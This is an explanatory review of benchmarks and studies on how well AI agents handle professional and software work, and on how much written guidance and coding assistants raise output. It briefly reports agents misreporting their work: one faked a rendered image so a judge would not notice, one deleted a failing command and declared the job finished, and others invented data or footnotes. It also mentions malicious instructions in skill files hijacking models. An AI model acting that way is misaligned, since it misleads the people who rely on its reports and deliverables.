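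These results may understate what an agent can do now. The researchers called the models directly, whereas an agent could write a program to compare the reports with the database. Models have also improved since late 2025, though a newer model isn't always better at this (GPT-5.2 scored 5.6 points below GPT-5.1). *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026) did test agents, on large collections of work files that depend on one another. The best combination of model and harness met nearly 70% of the criteria, with much worse results on the harder tasks. That figure counts individual criteria, so the share of tasks with no mistakes must be lower.

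### SkillsBench

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that written guidance works. The researchers gave agents 87 tasks from eight fields, with and without written guidance, called skills, that experts had selected. Contributors wrote each skill for a whole class of problems, and the researchers rejected any that gave away the answer to a task. They tested 18 combinations of model and harness, three times on each task. Skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

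Skills also helped more than a small model upgrade. In OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 42.1% of the tasks without skills and 53.1% with them. Its successor, Opus 4.8, solved 45.7% without skills and still gained 8.4 percentage points from the same skills.

The average gain of 16.6 points is probably larger than a firm would see on its ordinary work, because Li, Liu and colleagues rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Many of the most useful skills included details that the tests check, such as the exact format of a file. This need not be a flaw, since an employee also has to know what format the boss expects, but somebody has to write those details down first. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) notes that scores from earlier versions of the task set are not comparable because the tasks have changed.

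Skills added 28.8 points in natural science but 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics, where models already know the usual methods. Skills of short or standard length added about 20 points, while comprehensive documentation added only 0.7. On 13 of the 87 tasks, skills lowered the score, in some cases because the agent followed a heavy procedure when a simple one would have worked. A firm may therefore gain more from writing a good page for each job than from giving an agent its whole handbook.

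### Instruction files for coding agents

Over 60,000 public software projects include an instruction file for agents, and the companies that make coding agents recommend these files. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) found that they bring little benefit. The study tested four coding agents on 300 tasks from well-known projects and 138 from lesser-known ones whose developers had written their own instruction files.

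The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average. Files that the agents generated lowered it by 0.5% on the well-known projects and 2% on the others. None of these changes was statistically significant. The generated files also made the work 20% to 23% more expensive.

The agents did follow the instructions. They used uv, a Python tool, an average of 1.6 times per task when an instruction file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains much of the extra cost. Most instruction files included an overview of the project, but this did not help agents find the relevant code sooner, presumably because they could already find it by searching.

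Gloaguen and colleagues may have underestimated the value of instruction files for two reasons. They had a model rewrite the descriptions of the 138 tasks more precisely, which removed some of the gaps that a good file might have filled. Their tests also checked whether the code worked, but a developer may write a file to make agents follow the team's conventions, which working code can still break. A review, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), classes the results of this study and a later one, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), as null or conflicting.

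The contrast with SkillsBench makes sense if guidance helps mainly by supplying information an agent cannot easily find. An overview of the sales database would add little, because the agent can inspect it directly, but the rule about the two towns would change the figures in every report.

### Plans written by people

*EnterpriseOps-Gym* (Malay, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger gain from guidance. Its 1,150 tasks are set in a simulated company, where agents handle work such as customer complaints and staff records, with the company's policies included in the prompt. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed 37.4% of them. In a separate experiment on three difficult departments, the researchers gave agents a human-written, step-by-step plan for each task. Three weaker models improved by 14 to 35 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved by as much as 39.

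| Department | Sonnet 4.5 without a plan | With its own plan | With a person's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 16.7% | 27.4% | 55.7% |
| IT service | 17.6% | 22.2% | 33.3% |
| Human resources | 21.6% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

These gains count against the onboarding argument. The people who wrote the plans relied on the request, the tools and the policies in the prompt, all of which the agent also had. The plans therefore supplied reasoning rather than a missing document, and somebody had to do that reasoning again for every task. With the plans, a model of only 4 billion parameters completed 36% of the human resources tasks, compared with 32% for Opus 4.5 without them.

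One of the failures Malay and colleagues describe involves a written convention much like those in the sales report. The policy was to label a help article "suggested" if an automatic search had found it, but the agent found an article that way and labelled it "resolution". It also failed to email the customer, because it didn't look up the address, which was available through its tools.

### What agents write for themselves

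Patel's objection is about whether models learn from their own work, and skills that people write don't test that. Li, Liu and colleagues also had three agents write their own skills before attempting the tasks.

| Agent | Without skills | Change with experts' skills | Change with its own skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | +18.2 | −8.1 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | +19.7 | −11.3 |
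| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | +24.8 | −11.5 |

Some of the skills the agents wrote were wrong but worded confidently. In other cases, the agent never found the skill while solving the task, or writing the skill had taken effort away from the task. The agents wrote the skills before they had any experience to learn from, so their poor performance is not quite the failure Patel describes.

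In *Learning by Doing*, Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026) tested a system sold by their employer, Zep. Software turned a strong model's verified attempts at each task into skills. These skills raised the success rates of three weaker models on the same tasks by 4.5 to 18.8 points, mostly on tasks the strong model had solved. Some of the tasks came from EnterpriseOps-Gym, so a written record can evidently replace some of the planning that a person would otherwise do.

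In a separate test on ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent might have to cool an item and put it away, Chalef and colleagues used skills drawn from a small model's attempts. The gain matched or exceeded what earlier researchers reported from repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own attempts. This is the best evidence against Patel's claim that written instructions can't replace practice, but it comes from a vendor's test in a simple environment.

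The main tests also reused the same tasks, so they don't show that experience with one job helps with another. The method needs a reliable way to tell which attempts succeeded, because agents sometimes report success after failing. There is no automatic check that a sales report is right. The agent would have to learn from the manager's corrections, and she may fix a figure herself without mentioning it.

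Automatic learning also creates a security risk, because an agent that turns what it reads into procedures can store an attacker's instructions. Chalef and colleagues cite an experiment in which malicious instructions in skill files succeeded up to 80% of the time against leading models. A firm would therefore want a person to review new skills, which makes this kind of learning slower and more expensive.

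Tests of memory over several sessions are less encouraging than the ALFWorld result. *MemoryArena* (2026) reports that agents that scored almost perfectly on recalling long conversations did poorly when they had to use what they had learned in one session to complete a later task. For example, an agent may recall that the manager once moved two towns to the northern region but not realise that the change also affects this month's growth figures. Memory also has to be kept up to date, because old notes can cause errors if the firm redraws its regions.

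None of these experiments follows an agent through months of work at one firm, which is the comparison Patel has in mind. *EdgeBench* (2026) makes a related criticism, that agents usually solve short tests with what they already know. Its own 134 tasks let agents work for at least 12 hours with detailed feedback, which is still much less experience than an employee gets in a month.

On current evidence, Patel underestimated how much written guidance can do, but he was largely right that a person still has to do most of the learning. The employee who writes the sales report could probably write down the distributor rule and the two towns in an afternoon, and a current agent would usually follow them. She would include the phone call only if she thought to mention it. After she left, somebody else would have to notice when the rules stopped working and rewrite them.

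## How well do current agents do professional work when given files and tools?

If missing files and tools were the main obstacle, an agent that had both should finish whole assignments. Several benchmarks published since October 2025 test this on work that professionals devised or had already been paid for. The best model's work is as good as a professional's about three quarters of the time on one benchmark, but on another the best agent completes fewer than one project in six.

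### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models from OpenAI and other companies on work from 44 occupations. OpenAI recruited professionals with 14 years' experience on average to write 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote from a price list. The average task takes a professional about seven hours. Each prompt gives the full brief, and most tasks come with reference files.

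For 220 of the tasks, graders from the same occupation compared unlabelled work by a model and a professional. They judged the work of Claude Opus 4.1, from August 2025, to be as good as the professional's or better 47.6% of the time. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the best score, 74%, according to the Epoch AI review *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026).

A better prompt also helped. Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 one page of instructions telling it to turn its documents into images and check them for faults before submitting them. The share of runs in which it inspected its work rose from 15% to 97%, and graders preferred its work 5 percentage points more often. The prompt closed a real elicitation gap, but the gain was small compared with the difference between GPT-5, at about 39%, and GPT-5.2 Pro four months later.

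Two experts who graded the same comparison agreed only 71% of the time, so individual verdicts are noisy. Appearance also affects their verdicts. Opus 4.1 did best on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was more accurate.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for clients on the hiring site Upwork, including animations, 3D models, floor plans and music. The average project took the freelancer 29 hours and cost the client $633. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, met this standard on 2.5% of the projects.

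The scores have risen quickly, but the harness has improved along with the models. The table combines the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* with set-up details from Brand and Burnham and from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

| Model | Score available by | Set-up | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | One hour, little useful software installed | 2.1% |
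| Claude Opus 4.5 | February 2026 | Much longer limit, more software | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | Up to 24 hours, over 30 applications, a critic agent | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | The same | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | The same, with a larger budget | 15.8% |

Import AI (2026) reported that Fable 5 scored 16.1%, but according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, evaluators had scored only 218 of the 240 projects at that point.

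Nobody has published a run of an older model in the newest set-up, so the table can't show how much the harness contributed. But Opus 4.5 had far more time and software than Sonnet 4.5 and still failed 96% of the projects. Fable 5 completed almost twice as many projects as Opus 4.8 in the same harness. Its budget was $150 a project, compared with $50 for Opus 4.8, mostly because its tokens cost more. Both comparisons suggest that the model mattered more than access to tools.

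The critic agent inspects each result as a demanding client would, and the worker revises it until the critic approves it or the budget runs out. The Center for AI Safety says this improves results, because agents tend to overrate their own work, but gives no figure for the gain. AI judges also overrate the work. When the Center replaced human evaluators with an AI judge, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as people did. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and deliver a picture of the finished room. It built a crude 3D model and faked the picture with an image generator, which a judge would have to open the 3D file to notice.

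### Why the two benchmarks disagree

The best scores in February 2026 were 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Grading explains little of this difference, because both benchmarks compare an agent's work with a professional's and count ties as successes. The kind of work explains more. GDPval tasks are mostly research and writing, delivered as ordinary office documents. The Remote Labor Index favours projects that evaluators can judge by looking or listening, and models are generally weaker at images, sound and video than at text.

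Projects in the Remote Labor Index also take people about four times as long, but length alone doesn't seem to make them harder for agents, which succeed about as often on the benchmark's long projects as on its short ones. Agents take minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe a piece of music. On GDPval, by contrast, models did best on tasks under two hours and did steadily worse as tasks got longer.

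Some of the gap may come from missing tools. The Remote Labor Index runs on Linux, where professional programs such as Photoshop and Fusion 360 don't work, so agents have to use free alternatives.

Neither benchmark involves asking the client questions or revising work after feedback, and both supply all the necessary information and little else. APEX-Agents, a third benchmark that Brand and Burnham review, hides the relevant files among unrelated ones. Its tasks come from banking, consulting and law, and take about two hours. Opus 4.6 had the best score in February 2026, at 30%, but the designers had deliberately made the tasks harder for models. Brand and Burnham think that even perfect scores on all three benchmarks would mean that people delegate and check more of their work, as programmers already do, not that agents could replace them.

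### Junior bankers' assignments

*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 100 investment banking tasks. The project involved 502 current and former investment bankers, 172 of whom worked directly on the tasks. Each task resembles something a senior banker would ask a junior one to do, such as building a spreadsheet that shows how a merger would affect profits. The tasks take bankers five hours on average and up to 21. Agents get the client's files, a market data service and a database of company filings.

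A grading agent checks each result against about 150 criteria written by bankers, and its verdicts match bankers' verdicts 88% of the time. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, scored highest, with 58.1% of the weighted marks. Bankers gave 172 ratings to results from GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, with some results rated by more than one banker. They never judged a result ready to send to their boss unchanged. Lau and colleagues estimate that about 16% of GPT-5.4's results needed only light edits or none.

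The choice of harness made little difference to quality, but it affected speed.

| Harness | Score, Opus 4.6 | Score, GPT-5.2 | Minutes per task, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 53.0 | 54.5 | 30 |
| OpenCode | 53.2 | 56.1 | 16 |
| Goose | 52.9 | 56.7 | 17 |

Extra written context helped more clearly. When Lau and colleagues added banking definitions and conventions to the prompts, and then guidance on layout, scores rose significantly. This is good evidence for the onboarding argument. However, the normal prompts already included more information than a junior banker would be given, so a bank would have to write down much that its staff take for granted.

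### Weeks of work in one folder

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* may be the most realistic test of how well agents use context. Industry experts built its 91 tasks, which are grouped into four projects, each representing several weeks of work in a field such as data science or corporate strategy. The agent works through the weeks in order and produces spreadsheets, presentations and memos. Artificial Analysis grades the results against lists of criteria and also compares them in pairs on the quality of their analysis and presentation.

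In one benchmark of knowledge work, agents are given all the context they need, but it is scattered across thousands of files, including chat threads, emails and meeting transcripts. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that at the benchmark's launch in June 2026, Fable 5 met the highest share of criteria but met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met more than half the criteria. Requiring every criterion is a harsh measure, because a memo with one omission can still save its reader hours. The results on the 31 tasks are more worrying, because work that misses half its requirements probably needs redoing.

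### A researcher tries to hand over his work

Benchmarks need tasks that are easy to repeat and grade. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a less formal test from February, in which a researcher gave agents three pieces of his own work and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each.

Claude Code had to rebuild an interactive web page that runs an economic model with over forty parameters, using the original page and the paper that describes the model. It quickly produced a working site, but the forecasts were very different from the original's, and a feature for comparing scenarios was missing. The agent could have found the wrong forecasts by checking them against the original page.

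**Writing an article.** A researcher gave Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the results of a survey and his earlier articles. Its draft had no graphs, left out some of the survey questions and gave unsupported explanations. He sent about forty comments over two rounds. The revisions fixed some problems but introduced others, and he would have preferred to start again.

**Publishing an article.** Moving a finished text from Google Docs to the newsletter service Substack and to Epoch's website takes him about two hours. Claude, working in his browser, could not select the whole text and started copying it block by block. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, moved the main text to Substack but made up the footnotes.

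He gave even odds that agents would manage the website by late 2027, the publishing by mid-2028 and the article around the end of 2028. One person's verdict on three tasks is weak evidence about other jobs. He also says he could have done much more to improve the results, so the test is a better guide to ordinary use than to the limits of the models. The publishing result is probably the most outdated, since GPT-6 Astra was operating a video generator through Mollick's browser by September.

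### Reliability and average accuracy

An agent that solves 80% of tasks might fail on the same 20% every time, or on a different 20% each day. The average is the same, but a firm can plan around the first agent by keeping those tasks for people. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), from a group at Princeton University, therefore separates four properties from average accuracy, and argues that better models do not automatically improve them:

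- **Consistency** is whether the agent does the same thing when it repeats a task under the same conditions.
- **Robustness** is whether it copes when conditions change.
- **Predictability** is whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail.
- **Safety** is how much harm its failures do.

On the bankers' benchmark, GPT-5.4 produced nearly sendable work on 16% of tasks in a typical run, and succeeded in all three runs on 13%. If every task had the same 16% chance each time, it would have succeeded in all three runs on only 0.4%. The agent mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks each time, so running it again would not have fixed most of its failures.

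Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out hints such as where to find a figure in the files. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter prompts, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

Predictability matters because checking takes a long time. A GDPval task takes an expert 404 minutes, and reviewing a model's attempt takes 109 minutes. GPT-5 takes about 5 minutes to produce an attempt, and 39% of its attempts are good enough. An expert who reviews every attempt and redoes the bad ones spends 109 + 5 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes per task, which is only 1.12 times as fast as working alone. If GPT-5's work were no better but it flagged exactly which attempts were good, the expert could skip the reviews and the time per task would fall to about 251 minutes.

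Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing attempts on GDPval as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a false diagnosis. That is at most 2% of all its attempts, but Patwardhan and colleagues' estimates of time saved don't account for the harm from such mistakes. The Epoch researcher feared a mistake of this kind when ChatGPT's cursor moved over the button that would have sent the false footnotes to more than ten thousand subscribers.

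### When small errors compound

McAteer calculates that an agent that gets 95% of its steps right finishes a ten-step job about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰) if nobody repairs its mistakes. If it notices and repairs four out of five, only 1% of steps leave a lasting error, and it finishes about 90% of the time. On BankerToolBench, 2.3% of GPT-5.4's tool calls failed. At that rate, only about 10% of 100-call runs would have no failed calls, but agents recovered from most failures. The no-repair calculation also fits the Remote Labor Index poorly, because success there doesn't fall as projects get longer.

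Like the wrong methods on SciWorkBench, a wrong assumption usually produces no error message to prompt a fix. In one merger model, GPT-5.4 added $75 million of expected cost savings to the company's revenue, and the spreadsheet calculated the wrong result without showing an error. The simple sum is more accurate for mistakes like that.

An agent may also get rid of an error message without fixing the problem that caused it. While making a one-page company profile, GPT-5.4 wrote a program that crashed on a command for styling table borders. It deleted the command, left the borders unstyled and said the job was finished. The profile scored 11 out of 100.

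### Which failures would better access cure?

Lau and colleagues sorted the failing steps in GPT-5.4's runs into four groups. The last column is a judgement based on their examples.

| Failure | Share | Example | Would better access cure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty code or formulas | 41% | A merger spreadsheet with fixed numbers, so changing the price changes nothing | No, the agent had the software and had even written a function for adding formulas |
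| Faulty reasoning | 27% | Cost savings added to revenue | Partly, if somebody writes down the banking conventions |
| Giving up on a search | 18% | The same failed request for company filings, sent again and again | Mostly not, since the error message named a tool to try |
| Invented data | 13% | Made-up trial results for a drug whose maker had no filings in the database | It would supply the figures, but not stop the agent from inventing others |

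Most of these are failures of judgement, checking or persistence. The Epoch researcher saw similar failures, although he thought more context about his preferences would have improved the article. Agents on EnterpriseOps-Gym did better with human-written plans even though they already had the information they needed, which suggests that their failures were of a similar kind.

Scale Labs found that 46% of the failed Remote Labor Index projects in 2025 were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete, 18% had faulty files and 15% were inconsistent, such as a house that changed shape from one view to the next. Some projects had more than one fault. A one-hour limit could easily explain a truncated video, so longer runs and better software may have fixed many of the incomplete projects. They would help less with amateurish drawing. Fable 5 had a full day and professional-style software to design an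 engagement ring, and the Center for AI Safety still judged the result unprofessional.

All these scores predate GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, which OpenAI says leads in professional work and computer use. The detailed breakdown of failures is older still and describes a model from March. A newer model may write better spreadsheet code, but only a new breakdown would show whether it still invents figures.

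## Have coding assistants raised the output of software firms?

Software is the closest thing to a real test of whether integrating existing models would raise output, because programmers adopted AI early, already work on computers, and can catch many of a model's mistakes with tests. By 2026, programmers with AI tools were producing far more code than before, but the number of programs they released rose much less, and people did not spend more time on the new apps.

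### METR's two trials

The best-known early experiment found that AI made programmers slower. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's study of 16 developers who completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

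Becker (2025), in *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, suggests several causes, based partly on screen recordings. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers often knew the solution already, so explaining it to a model could take longer than typing it. They also had to check what the model wrote. Becker guesses that suggestions might need to be right 95% to 99% of the time before developers could accept them quickly. Handing over one task can slow down the next if the developer has to work out how the model did the first.

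METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The table shows how much longer or shorter tasks took when developers could use AI.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The 16 developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the same developers, second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

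METR does not trust the new figures, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had not submitted some of their tasks. One developer avoided submitting jobs that would take him 20 hours alone but that AI could finish in two. Suppose a developer has 40 hours of ordinary work, on which AI saves 4% of his time, and one such 20-hour job. If he submits only the ordinary work, the trial measures a saving of 4%. Across all 60 hours of work, AI would have saved him about a third of his time.

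Other problems made the results less clear. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put more people off taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took, and one developer finished none of the tasks he had to do without AI.

METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than it measured, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) adjusts for the missing tasks and developers, using assumptions chosen to favour a high figure, and raises the overall speed-up from 6% to about 20%. So the slowdown had probably ended by early 2026, but the trial does not support a doubling of speed.

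### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double the number of changes they merged within twelve months. Programmers propose changes to shared code in pull requests, and merging a request adds its changes to the code. The company did not limit their spending on AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

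Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's own measure, merged pull requests per engineer, rose 2.31-fold.

AI may not have caused all of this. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change in co-workers' output over the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. Starting to use AI added about 12%, and the rest came as developers used it more. But the tools were not assigned at random, and busy developers may use more AI. Two stricter methods gave gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual level. He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows over time.

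It is also unclear whether developers learned to get more out of the same models or benefited from better ones. In the first case, the company was closing an adoption gap; in the second, it was waiting for better technology. Three new Claude models came out during the study, each while use was already climbing steeply. When the researchers tested an invented release date, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones, so the data can't separate the two explanations.

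The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though a target like this tempts people to split their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. This is good evidence that the developers did more work, though it doesn't show what the work was worth to customers.

Starting to use AI also raised output more in newer projects, by 44% in those created since 2022 compared with 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. This is consistent with METR's first trial, where the projects were on average more than ten years old.

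The extra code had to go through review. The company merged or considered 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by automated tools rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, but that measure can miss defects and code that is hard to maintain.

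*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in public AI projects, changes with signs of AI authorship got a human review less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

He and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper bound rather than an industry average, because the company had unlimited access to tools, many new projects and a strong push from management. Spending on Claude Code reached $856 per developer in April 2026, or roughly $19 per pull request, which is modest compared with engineers' salaries.

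### From code to software that people use

More work remains between a merged change and a finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured several stages of development for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

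| Measure | Level after adoption, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The 180% increase that people often quote from this study is in commits, while releases rose by 30%. Earlier tools show the same pattern, with autocomplete alone raising lines of code by 228% and releases by 10%.

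Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces for apps and other programs. New apps increased sharply on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, less on Google Play, and hardly at all on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four marketplaces, and a larger share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

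The study probably misses some of the benefit. It leaves out most software that firms write for themselves or sell to other businesses, including software from the kind of company that He and colleagues studied. Each release can also contain more improvements than it used to, which a count of releases doesn't show. Even so, a near-tripling of commits doesn't mean that the amount of useful software nearly tripled.

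### Why faster coding gives a smaller overall gain

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, explains much of this shrinkage. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Suppose a product takes 100 hours, of which 40 are coding. If coding becomes five times faster, it takes 8 hours and the total falls to 68, which makes the whole job about 1.47 times faster.

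| Case | Coding hours | Other hours | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 40 | 60 | 1.00 |
| Coding five times faster | 8 | 60 | 1.47 |
| Coding takes no time at all | 0 | 60 | 1.67 |
| Coding five times faster, other work 20% slower | 8 | 72 | 1.25 |
| Coding five times faster, other work twice as fast | 8 | 30 | 2.63 |

The other 60 hours go on deciding what to build, reviewing the code, testing it and releasing it. These hours may increase when AI writes the code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging. Once coding is fast, most of the remaining gain is in the other steps, as the last row shows, which is why firms are also automating review and testing.

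The result depends heavily on how much of the work is coding. Dubach (2026) puts the share at 25% to 35%, in which case coding five times faster would make the whole job 1.25 to 1.39 times faster. Demirer's figures are consistent with a similar share. If coding became 2.8 times faster, like commits, and the whole job became 1.3 times faster, like releases, coding would be about 36% of the work. This is only a rough check, because counts of commits and releases don't measure speed directly.

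Demirer and colleagues use a stricter model, in which extra code adds little to output without more human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between code and human effort, where zero would mean that code could not replace human effort at all. At that elasticity, if the two count equally at one stage of production, doubling the code with the same human effort raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%.

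Demand is another limit, one that Amdahl's law does not cover. A firm might speed up every step and still find that customers want no more software or have no time to try it. It could still benefit by charging less or employing fewer programmers, but not by selling more products.

### The port of Bun in 11 days

AI can speed up a whole project far more when the other steps are already done. Bun, a program for running and building JavaScript software, was written in the programming language Zig. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes using Claude to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. The work took 11 days in May. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

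At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, and at least two others, which saw only the changes, looked for reasons it was wrong. Within minutes of the first full run, some copies were interfering with each other's work, so Sumner changed their instructions. Usage cost about $165,000 at list prices, which is less than the cost of employing three engineers for a year if each costs over $55,000.

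Sumner had already decided what to build, because the new version had to behave exactly like the old one. Bun also had a test suite with over a million checks that worked in either language. In terms of Amdahl's law, coding was therefore much more than 40% of the job, which is rare for a software project. The port still introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. Most occurred where similar-looking code behaves differently in the two languages.

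Releasing the port took longer than coding it. Sumner merged it on 14 May, but on 19 July the latest numbered release of Bun was still the Zig version, according to Willison. But Sumner says that Claude Code had run on the port since 17 June, and Willison found evidence for this in his own copy of the tool.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and he used a version of Claude Fable 5 that was not yet public. Nobody has repeated the job with an older model, so it is unclear how much of the result came from the model and how much from the harness. He also says the team would never have attempted the port without AI. The benefit was therefore a more stable program, which may be worth much less than three years of an engineer's time.

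### Anthropic's own development

Anthropic should be close to the best case for integration, since it makes the models and its staff can use them first. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), it reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May.

This share is a poor measure of speed. If a programmer still writes 100 lines a day and Claude adds 400, Claude writes 80% of the code and the total is five times as large. If Claude writes 80 of the same 100 lines, its share is also 80%, but the total is unchanged. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States. According to the page that accompanies the paper's data, this raised code contributions by only 3.6%.

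Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up its overall work are much lower than its share of AI-written code might suggest. In August 2026 the company said that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In its September report on Claude Opus 5.5, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

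An outside review in November put the figure higher. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on 11 weeks of examining internal data and interviewing staff. It found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on an index of benchmarks (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the reason. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. If that share applies to the 0.9 increase, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

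The estimate is fragile. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The index also covers tasks with clear answers, so it may overstate how much more useful the models became. Outsiders cannot check the conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that AI was speeding up the company's research but it was hard to say exactly how much (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

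Better models are Anthropic's product, so this measure is closer to final output than a count of merged changes is. An acceleration of 1.4 to 1.9 times would be a very large gain for any company. But the figure comes from a firm with unreleased models, exceptional staff and benchmarks that show whether its main product has improved, and most software firms have none of these.

### What programmers say about their own speed

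In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model reported much larger gains, saying they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and individual gains are not the same as company-wide gains. METR had raised similar objections to a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, and had also criticised its small sample and question wording.

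The two figures don't necessarily conflict. If half of the work became 12 times faster and the other half stayed the same, the whole would be 1.85 times faster by Amdahl's law. But the 12-fold figure may also be far too high, because METR's first trial showed that developers can be wrong even about whether AI saved them time on tasks they had just finished.

Part of the difficulty is that AI changes which tasks people choose. Someone might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of two days, but if they would never have built it by hand, the large speed-up adds little value. In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers and asked separately about speed and value. The median worker reported being 3 times as fast but creating only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, according to Angels Den. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and enthusiasts were probably more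 likely to answer.

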